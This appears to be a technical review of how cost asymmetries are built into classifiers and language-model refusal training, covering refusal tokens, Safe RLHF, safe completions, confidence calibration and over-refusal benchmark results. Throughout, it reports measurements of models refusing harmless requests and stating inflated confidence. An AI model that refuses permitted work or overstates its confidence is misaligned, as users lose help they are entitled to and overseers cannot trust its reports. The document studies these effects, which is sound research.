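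For models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point, Menon and colleagues expect shifting the scores during training to give the same result as shifting them afterwards. A deep network's loss has many low points, and shifting the scores during training can lead to a different one. Menon and colleagues also warn against doing both, which is another way of applying the error asymmetry twice.

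The benefit of tuning suggests that the networks' scores were poorly calibrated. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) shows that a shift after training can give unbiased results only if the network is calibrated on its training distribution. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) considers how the class frequencies implied by a network's predictions may not match those in its training data. Basing the shift on the implied frequencies raised the accuracy of six existing methods on each of two datasets, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

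*Training Over-parameterized Models with Non-decomposable Objectives* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2021) extended the shifted loss to costs that don't depend only on class frequencies. Narasimhan and Menon tried to raise the lowest recall of any class, where recall is the share of a class's images that the network identifies correctly. On the unbalanced CIFAR-10, the lowest recall was 0.56 with ordinary training, 0.62 with a weighted loss and 0.73 with the shifted loss. Shifting an ordinary network's scores after training gave 0.71.

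Training with a shifted loss showed its largest advantage on CIFAR-100. Both the shifted loss and the decision-time shift brought the lowest recall among the 100 classes to about 0.1, but average recall was 0.39 with the shifted loss and 0.28 with the decision-time shift. The decision-time shift requires an adjustment for each class, and the researchers fitted these on 5,000 held-out images, or about 50 per class, so errors in the adjustments may explain part of the difference. When the aim was only to balance the rarest tenth of the classes against the rest, the decision-time shift did better on the weaker group, with a recall of 0.45 against 0.41.

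These results show that a well-designed loss can sometimes beat adjustment after training, especially with many classes. The choice of loss also matters a lot, since ordinary weights did far worse than either kind of shift.

### Retraining only the last layer

Engineers often keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which is a linear model of the features that the earlier layers produce. The retraining data are often not separable, so loss weights still affect the result. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out which loss weight is best.

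They aimed for equal error rates in a common class and a rare one. With plenty of data, the rare class should have a weight equal to the ratio of the class sizes, $r$. With limited data it needs more. If $p$ is the rare class's share of the examples and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the best weight is

$$r + (r-1)\frac{\delta}{2p-\delta}$$

Suppose a fifth of the examples belong to the rare class and there are five examples per feature. The class ratio is 4, but the formula gives a weight of 7. At 2.5 examples per feature, the formula's denominator is zero, and no weight can make the error rates equal. The formula assumes Gaussian data and squared-error loss.

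Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network to recognize straight hair in photographs of celebrities. With only 20 examples, the larger weight from the formula gave a much lower error rate on the worse-classified class than weighting by the class ratio did. They mainly compare weighting with discarding examples of the common class, and weighting performs better because it uses all the data.

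Their equations can also show the effect of moving the threshold. If the average of each class in the example with a weight of 7 is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the unweighted model misclassifies about 9.4% of the rare class. The best weight lowers the higher of the two classes' error rates to 5.5%, but moving the unweighted model's threshold to the midpoint lowers it to 4.2%. A heavy weight makes the model rely more on the few rare examples, so chance differences among them distort the direction of its boundary. Moving the threshold wouldn't work quite as well in practice, because an engineer would have to estimate the midpoint from the same limited data.

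## Experiments on training language models to refuse

Developers who train a language model to refuse rarely specify how heavily to weigh harmful answers against unnecessary refusals. They set this weighting indirectly, through the share of refusals in the training data, the labels they give borderline requests, and the rewards they attach to different answers.

The share of refusals in the training data can affect how a model responds to unrelated requests. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on general instructions plus about 2,000 refusals of questions that concerned recent events or left the date unclear. The model then refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. As few as 200 refusals had a noticeable effect. Adding one similar but answerable question for each refusal prevented the increase.

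Borderline examples labeled "answer" can make a model better at telling which questions to refuse, as well as more willing to answer. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues added about 1,000 such examples to a training set with 10,000 refusals. Refusals of answerable questions fell from 32% to 18%. Correct refusals became rarer in two of the five categories of question, became more common in two and stayed the same in one.

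Policy determines which borderline requests get the label "refuse". Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing called for refusing any prompt that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for it. The newer policy bases refusal on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview of car thieves' methods is now acceptable. A change like this alters the effective cost ratio even if no one states a number.

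### The hidden threshold

Suppose that answering a harmful request costs $C$, refusing a harmless one costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. By Elkan's formula, the best policy refuses a request when its probability $p$ of being harmful satisfies

$$p > \frac{1}{1+C}$$

Refusal training builds this threshold into the model. If the model refuses a given request with probability $a$, the average cost is $a(1-p) + (1-a)pC$, which is linear in $a$ and therefore lowest when $a$ is either 0 or 1. With $C = 99$, a perfectly trained model always answers requests with a 0.5% risk and always refuses those with a risk of 2% or 60%. If the developer later decides that $C$ should be 9, the model should start answering the 2% requests and keep refusing the 60% ones. But it currently refuses both every time, so the developer can't use its refusals to distinguish them and has to retrain the model for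 the new ratio.

Actual training is a little less absolute, because developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy under such a penalty. Applied to this problem, their result means that training multiplies the model's original odds of refusing by

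$$\exp\left(\frac{p(1+C)-1}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At the threshold, the exponent is zero and the odds don't change. With $C = 99$ and $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 55 at a risk of 5% and more than 100 million at 20%. The refusal rate therefore carries some information about the risk near the threshold and almost none well above it. Even near the threshold, someone would need to know the original odds for each request to recover the risk.

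Developers sometimes describe the threshold in words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same message. For some tasks, the model should decline even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Those figures correspond to cost ratios of 999 and 999,999. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large, which implies a ratio below 1. The model therefore has to judge both the risk and the cost ratio for each request, and readers can't determine either one from its answer alone.

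An operator can get some information from an ordinary model's output. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) used the probabilities that seven models gave to possible first tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict what kind of response would follow. On about 3,000 chats, a simple classifier distinguished refusals, greetings, thanks and substantive answers with 97% to nearly 100% accuracy. The test was easy, since the refusals came from openly harmful prompts. The classifier also measures the tendency to decline rather than the chance of harm. Requests such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese", with no sentence attached, produced first-token probabilities much like those for refusals.

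### A price on harm

In reinforcement learning, developers can make the trade-off between helpfulness and harm explicit by scoring the two separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. They then trained the language model to maximize the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, so a larger $\lambda$ penalizes harm more.

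Developers can set a limit on the average cost instead of choosing $\lambda$ themselves. Training then raises $\lambda$ when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is below the limit. This resembles the hospital that limits its rate of missed cases instead of stating a cost ratio. Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable $\lambda$ with seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. Values of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one goal but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than the adjustable $\lambda$.

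Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. Each round added new data, including prompts from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers, so the adjustable weight $\lambda$ can't explain all of the improvement. A policymaker also couldn't easily interpret $\lambda$ as a cost ratio, because it multiplies a score with no natural unit.

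Later methods still separated helpfulness from harm but changed how the model is trained or how harm is limited. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with a simpler supervised method, HC-RLHF is designed to satisfy the limit on harm with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of its average.

Chittepu and colleagues left the language model unchanged and applied the trade-off when choosing its answers. For each prompt, they generated several answers and chose the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. A small set of prompts is enough to find the $\lambda$ that meets a given limit, and changing the limit requires only a new $\lambda$. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the right value was 0.6. Smaller values violated the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

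When separate reward and cost models scored the results, this method was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first, though its ratings differed little between values of $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the small differences to the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the scoring models are probably also biased towards the method, because they resemble the models that picked the answers.

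### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues found a way to adjust how readily a single trained model refuses. They started each refusal in the training data with a special "refuse" token and every other answer with a "respond" token. The trained model predicts this token first, so the operator can read the probability of the refuse token and insert it whenever its probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

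They trained Llama 3 8B on a general dataset, UltraChat, together with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 answerable contrast questions from the CoCoNot dataset. The CoCoNot refusals fall into five categories: requests that treat the model as human, questions with no determinate answer, incomplete questions, safety concerns, and requests that exceed the model's abilities. The test had 1,000 questions the model should refuse and 379 it should answer, and another language model judged the responses. The table shows the percentage of questions the model refused.

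| Model and setting | Humanizing | Indeterminate | Incomplete | Safety | Unsupported | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special tokens | 84.0 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 99.2 | 87.7 | 18.2 |
| One refuse token, no threshold | 87.8 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 99.5 | 90.4 | 13.3 |
| One refuse token, threshold 0.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 22.8 |
| Five refuse tokens, no threshold | 85.2 | 85.6 | 88.8 | 99.2 | 85.4 | 11.6 |
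| Five refuse tokens, threshold 0.1 for humanizing and indeterminate | 90.1 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 98.7 | 89.2 | 11.9 |

With the tokens but no threshold, the model made more correct refusals and fewer wrongful ones. Setting the threshold at 0.1 then increased both kinds of refusal, and the overall scores that Jain and colleagues report imply about 28 more correct refusals and 36 more wrongful ones. If all errors of the same kind are equally bad, this threshold is worthwhile when answering a request the model should refuse is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

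Five refuse tokens let the operator weigh wrongful refusals against missed ones differently for each kind of request. Lowering the threshold for only two categories gave about 21 more correct refusals and one more wrongful refusal. Jain and colleagues picked those thresholds on the test questions, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions. Switching off one category's token mostly affected only that category, except for humanizing requests, which overlap with the others. The model may refuse to give a stock tip, for example, because it lacks current prices or because financial advice seems unsafe.

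The threshold directly controls only the first token of a response and affects the rest indirectly. In one count, 29 of 1,048 responses that began with the refuse token went on to answer, and 46 of 323 that began with the respond token refused. Many of the 29 said that an AI has no opinions and then summarized other people's, which seems reasonable. In a separate experiment on questions about dates, the rate of wrongful refusals was at least about 35% at every threshold, because the model had already learned from the general training data to decline some questions.

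The probability was only roughly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.27 between predicted and actual refusal rates, or 0.23 after a simple correction. It also estimates whether the training data would pair such a request with a refusal, and the people who built the data had already decided how much risk to accept. An operator who sets the threshold at $1/(1+C)$ would add more caution on top of theirs.

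Very dangerous requests would need much lower thresholds than the experiments tried. If the probability of harm is calibrated, a threshold of 0.1 implies that complying with a harmful request is only 9 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The model also refused over 99% of the safety questions without any threshold, so the test could show almost no improvement where mistakes matter most.

### Instructions, post-training and internal activations

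Operators can also try to change refusals by adding an instruction or by altering a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with further training, using a task where refusal has nothing to do with danger. They gave three image-reading models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images.

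The instruction was to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence. In steering, the internal method, the researchers averaged a model's activations separately for questions it naturally refused and those it naturally answered, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model ran. The training methods used 10,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning imitates good answers, while SimPO, DPO and ORPO learn from pairs of better and worse ones. The table gives refusal rates in percent, and only the second column of figures gives rates with the instruction.

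| Model | Unmodified | Instruction | Steering | SimPO | DPO | ORPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 21.9 | 20.0 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 39.9 | 38.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 94.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO had by far the most consistent effect. ORPO also includes an imitation term, which may explain the similarity. But many responses combined a refusal with an attempt to answer, up to 31% after supervised fine-tuning and 33% after ORPO on the smallest model.

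An instruction is easy to change, but its effect is hard to predict. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it lowered the refusal rate by about 8 percentage points for both InternVL models and raised it by 15 points for Qwen. Suresh and colleagues found that steering raised refusals by 1 to 15 points across all the instructions and positions they tried, without retraining. An operator could in principle adjust the steering strength like a threshold, though the experiments used one fixed strength for each model.

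Every main test question called for a refusal, so a model could score well by refusing too much. To check for this, the researchers asked the models to describe images, and none refused. They also gave the models a standard set of multimodal exam questions, and accuracy did not measurably change. These checks rule out blanket refusal, but they don't include answerable questions close to the boundary, like Jain and colleagues' contrast questions, so wrongful refusals of such questions could have gone unnoticed.

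### A partial answer as a third action

These methods mainly change how often a model refuses. OpenAI's safe-completion training also changes what the model can do instead of refusing. Yuan and colleagues first train the model to choose between answering directly, giving only high-level guidance, and declining with an explanation and alternatives. They then reward each answer by the product of its safety and helpfulness scores, so a good partial answer can score higher than a bare refusal or a dangerous full answer.

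They tested it on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. Between two models that differ only in safety training, the new method made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety on openly malicious prompts stayed about the same overall, with a small decline for requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4 among safe responses only, rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety information scores 2 and suitable alternatives can score 3.

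GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was safer than the refusal-trained o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though it is also a stronger model in general.

The graders in these tests used the same OpenAI policy that the models were trained on. Human reviewers who never saw the policy reached similar results on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

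GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Penalizing every harmful answer equally would ignore this difference.

The value of a partial answer depends on how much help it gives each kind of user. Suppose it loses a share $b$ of the benefit to an honest user and still allows a share $h$ of the harm. The average costs are then:

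| Action | Average cost | At $p=0.02$, $C=99$, $b=0.3$, $h=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | $pC$ | 1.98 |
| Partial answer | $(1-p)b + phC$ | 0.39 |
| Refusal | $1-p$ | 0.98 |

In this example, a partial answer is best when the risk is between about 0.3% and 12%. A system that can only accept or refuse has to refuse nearly all of these requests, and no threshold can make its expected loss as low as the partial answer's.

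For any cost ratio, a partial answer is the best choice at some level of risk if $b + h < 1$, where $b$ is the share of the benefit that honest users lose and $h$ is the share of the harm that the answer still allows. A system that refused at random with probability $b$ would deny honest users the same share of the benefit and allow a share $1-b$ of the harm, so a partial answer has to allow less harm than that.

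Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and tested them on 20 models. On the dual-use versions, 58% of high-level answers to the original question were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, 19% of answers were unsafe. A vague answer can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point, so leaving out the steps doesn't guarantee a small $h$. However, the models chose which kind of answer to give, and they may have switched to safer tasks mainly when the requests were milder.

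A partial answer can also do harm if the user doesn't know it is partial. Anthropic wants its models to either help as well as they can or make clear that they are holding back, though not necessarily why. An engineer who mistakes an incomplete safety procedure for a complete one could be worse off than if the model had refused, which would make $b$ greater than 1.

### What an outside threshold cannot do

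Training determines which responses a threshold can select from and how good they are. Even the method of Chittepu and colleagues, which compares whole answers, can choose only among those the unchanged model produces. If none of them is both safe and useful, no value of $\lambda$ will help. An operator can send risky requests to a weaker model, but that makes the whole answer worse, while a well-trained model can leave out only the dangerous details.

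Training can also let the model use everything it understands about a request when it writes the answer. Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts that ask for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering problem but refused the other, which is slightly more suggestive of harm. GPT-5 withheld the details even when given the first prompt, because its training focuses on what the answer would enable. It suggested safety standards and offered to draw up a list of questions for the manufacturer.

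Models don't always apply this understanding when they answer. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts to which each model had responded unsafely and asked it, in a fresh conversation, how it should respond. GPT-5.4 often said it should limit its help or refuse, although it had already given unsafe details. Responses also varied with the wording of a request. When the researchers phrased each dual-use request in five ways, the models responded safely to all five only 53% of the time on average, and for a quarter of the requests they gave a mixture of safe and unsafe responses.

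Safe-completion training still builds the relative seriousness of errors into the model, with two hidden thresholds instead of one. A developer could try to make those thresholds explicit by training the model to begin full answers, partial answers and refusals with different tokens, then choosing among the three based on the tokens' probabilities and how serious each kind of error currently is. Jain and colleagues' five refuse tokens come close to this, but all five lead to refusals.

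## Measured side effects of refusal training

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also distort its confidence and make it refuse harmless requests. Researchers have seldom measured how refusal training alone affects confidence. Nearly all the evidence comes from post-training in general, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It concerns a model's confidence that its answer is correct, not its estimate that a request is harmful.

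### How rewards distort confidence

Suppose the evidence on a multiple-choice question gives A a 60% chance of being correct, B 30% and C 10%. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, uses a proper loss, so the model does best by outputting those same probabilities. Suppose reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. A model that picks each option with those probabilities averages 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while a model that always picks A averages 0.60. Training therefore pushes A's probability towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. Because expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, refusal training also pushes refusal rates towards 0 or 1.

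A model can also state its confidence in words. If the reward does not depend on this stated confidence, the model has no incentive to make it accurate, and other parts of training may raise it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research in which reward models often gave higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they were correct.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the stated confidence into the reward. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its confidence. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model states a confidence of $q$, the average reward is

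$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is $p$ itself. Doing so gives an expected score of $p^2$, so the model still scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

Not every proper score works here. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so training could favour the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that squared error avoids this problem because it is bounded.

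### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known measurement is a pair of calibration plots for multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but matched it much less well after reinforcement learning.

Smaller open models show a similar change. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, was 0.093 higher after preference training than after the supervised stage before it. The comparison is observational, since the stages also differ in their data.

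In a more controlled experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were uncertain. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

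| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.37, apparently only because accuracy rose. That error equals the share of questions the model got wrong, which suggests that its stated confidence was near 100% for almost every answer. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error grew to 0.46, again the share of wrong answers. Stated confidence also ranked correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance. Recalibrating it would be useless, because a threshold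 can't separate answers that all have the same score.

The information was still recoverable. The separate classifier read the model's questions and answers and predicted which answers were correct, which removed most of the calibration error without changing how the model answered. This decision-time repair requires training and running a second large model. Including confidence in the reward did slightly better with only one model.

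Pretrained models aren't always well calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it tested on mathematics, and found that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards increased the models' overconfidence. GPT-4's good calibration on multiple-choice questions may therefore be weak evidence about calibration on longer written solutions. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for this increase, proving that such rewards produce updates that don't consistently improve calibration.

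Other results are milder. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Calibration got worse, but not by a statistically significant amount. Moon also cites a 2022 study in which models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated until the researchers tuned a single temperature, a number that rescales all the model's scores. Post-training had mostly changed the scale of those models' scores, which recalibration can correct.

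According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), even after training that rewards calibration, a model's stated confidence often clusters on a few values, which leaves an operator few useful thresholds. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports that squared-error rewards give a weak signal for long answers. Two sampled answers make different claims, so the difference in their rewards mostly reflects which claims they contain rather than how well the model judged them.

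The closest measurement for refusals comes from *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request. It scored the predictions with $d'$, which measures how well they separate refusals from answers, with 0 meaning not at all. The models did well overall, scoring 2.4 to 3.5, but GPT-5.2 scored 1.78 on clearly safe requests and only 0.51 on those that leaned safe. An operator who applied a threshold to such predictions would find them least reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, where the threshold matters most. The predictions are also about whether the model will refuse, which may differ from whether it should.

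### Stating the cost in the prompt

A model that declines a question because its answer might be wrong makes the same kind of choice as one that declines because the answer might be dangerous. The first case is a good test of error penalties applied at decision time, because the penalty for an error is easier to state and researchers can check the answers.

Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

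$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula). Answering then earns 0.2 on average at 80% confidence and loses 0.2 at 70%. At $t = 0.99$ the penalty is 99, and the model should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 1%, which is Elkan's threshold again.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a single model could be best at every target if the prompt states which one applies. If the prompt doesn't, the developer has to choose a compromise during training, and no imperfect model can be best for everyone. This is the case for adjusting at decision time, but it depends on the model following the stated target.

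*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), an early test, used prompts that listed the points for a correct answer, an error and a refusal. The penalties ranged from an eighth of the reward for a correct answer to eight times that reward. According to Moon, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew but didn't make the choices that would have maximized their scores. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

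*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models abstained about equally often at every penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then used a simple rule to decide whether each model should answer or abstain, based on its stated confidence and the known penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised every model's score when the penalty was 10 or more. On a scale where answering nothing scores 0, GPT-5 nano improved from −0.69 to almost 0, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models still scored below 0, so abstaining on every question would have been better. The rule was correct, but the stated confidence was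 inaccurate, with calibration errors above 0.47 for every model on this exam, and needed recalibration first.

Moon's experiment distinguishes how readily models abstain from whether they respond to the stated target. At a target of 0.75, an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% across the 12 models. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it. The worst model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low target and answering at a higher one.

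To rule out the possibility that these models lacked a usable estimate of their own accuracy, Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked them whether to give that answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, a model should answer when the target is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a measure where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the target, the models averaged 0.037.

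The models were small, and larger ones respond more. Moon reports that in a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by always abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B used both its confidence and the stated threshold but gave its confidence too little weight. A one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

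Moon also tried an external threshold. The model judged in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, and Moon recalibrated the resulting probability before comparing it with the target. This guarantees that a higher target never leads to more answers. With calibration data from the same questions, the threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a target of 0.5. But when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another, it did worse than the instruction at 0.75. Applying the error asymmetry at decision time still requires calibration data that resemble actual use.

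Training a model to follow any stated error penalty has proved hard. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with different targets, but its decisions didn't consistently follow targets missing from the training data. Adding one line to the prompt also made it stop abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which tries to solve this problem, describes two explanations for earlier failures: sampling targets across the whole range makes training noisy, and one model may lack the capacity to serve every target. Moon cites a 2025 study that favours training the penalty into the model. Models trained for one penalty each beat an external threshold when the penalty was high, while a single model that read the penalty in its prompt responded weakly to it. This approach requires a separate model for every penalty.

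### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is easier to measure than calibration because it only requires prompts that people agree are safe. XSTest, one of the oldest over-refusal benchmarks, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) cites a safe prompt about how to "kill a process" on a computer, which XSTest pairs with an unsafe request. The over-refusal rate is usually the share of the 250 safe prompts that a model refuses. OR-Bench is newer and larger, and researchers often use its hard subset of 1,319 prompts.

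Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran these and other benchmarks on six models in August 2026. The table gives refusal rates in percent. The first three benchmarks contain harmless requests, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
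| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest no longer distinguishes these models much, but the harder benchmarks still do. Their prompts are difficult by design, so a 20% refusal rate on them doesn't mean that a model refuses a fifth of everyday requests. Attributing every refusal to a model's training can also be misleading. In the two rows for Opus 5, Anthropic's separate classifier stopped 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and the model itself refused only 6.2%.

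Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two refusal rates across models. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions. If models differed only in how well they could tell the two kinds of request apart, the better ones would make fewer errors of both kinds. The positive correlation suggests that much of the difference between models comes from their hidden thresholds for refusing.

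A refusal rate alone therefore can't rank models. *RefusalBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, subtracts each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. The same subtraction with the HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard rates in the table above gives 75 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 66 for Haiku 4.5, although Haiku refuses more of the harmful prompts. But this difference is the right measure only if the number of times worse a harmful answer is than a wrongful refusal equals the ratio of harmless to harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful answer would have to be 9,999 times worse than a wrongful refusal.

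Anthropic reports how often Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses and refused benign requests on its own test prompts, without the classifiers it uses in production. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless and the model refused no benign requests. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service, 99.53% of responses to harmful requests were harmless and the model refused 0.34% of benign requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, adding the system prompt is worthwhile when a harmful answer is at least 70 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Three other Claude models also became safer and more likely to over-refuse with their system prompts. Instructions can thus shift a trained model's balance between the two errors, even if they can't set it to a chosen ratio.

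### More safety data, more refusals

Varying the safety data in one model's training can show what causes refusals in a way that comparing finished models can't, because finished models differ in many ways. Federico Bianchi and colleagues did this with LLaMA models in 2023. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, made the models much safer. When the training set included too many safety examples, the models began to refuse safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones.

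Training a model to refuse some questions can make it refuse others. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about recent events, and it also refused some ordinary trivia. Adding similar but answerable questions to the training data prevented this, so the amount of refusal data matters less than the other examples included with it.

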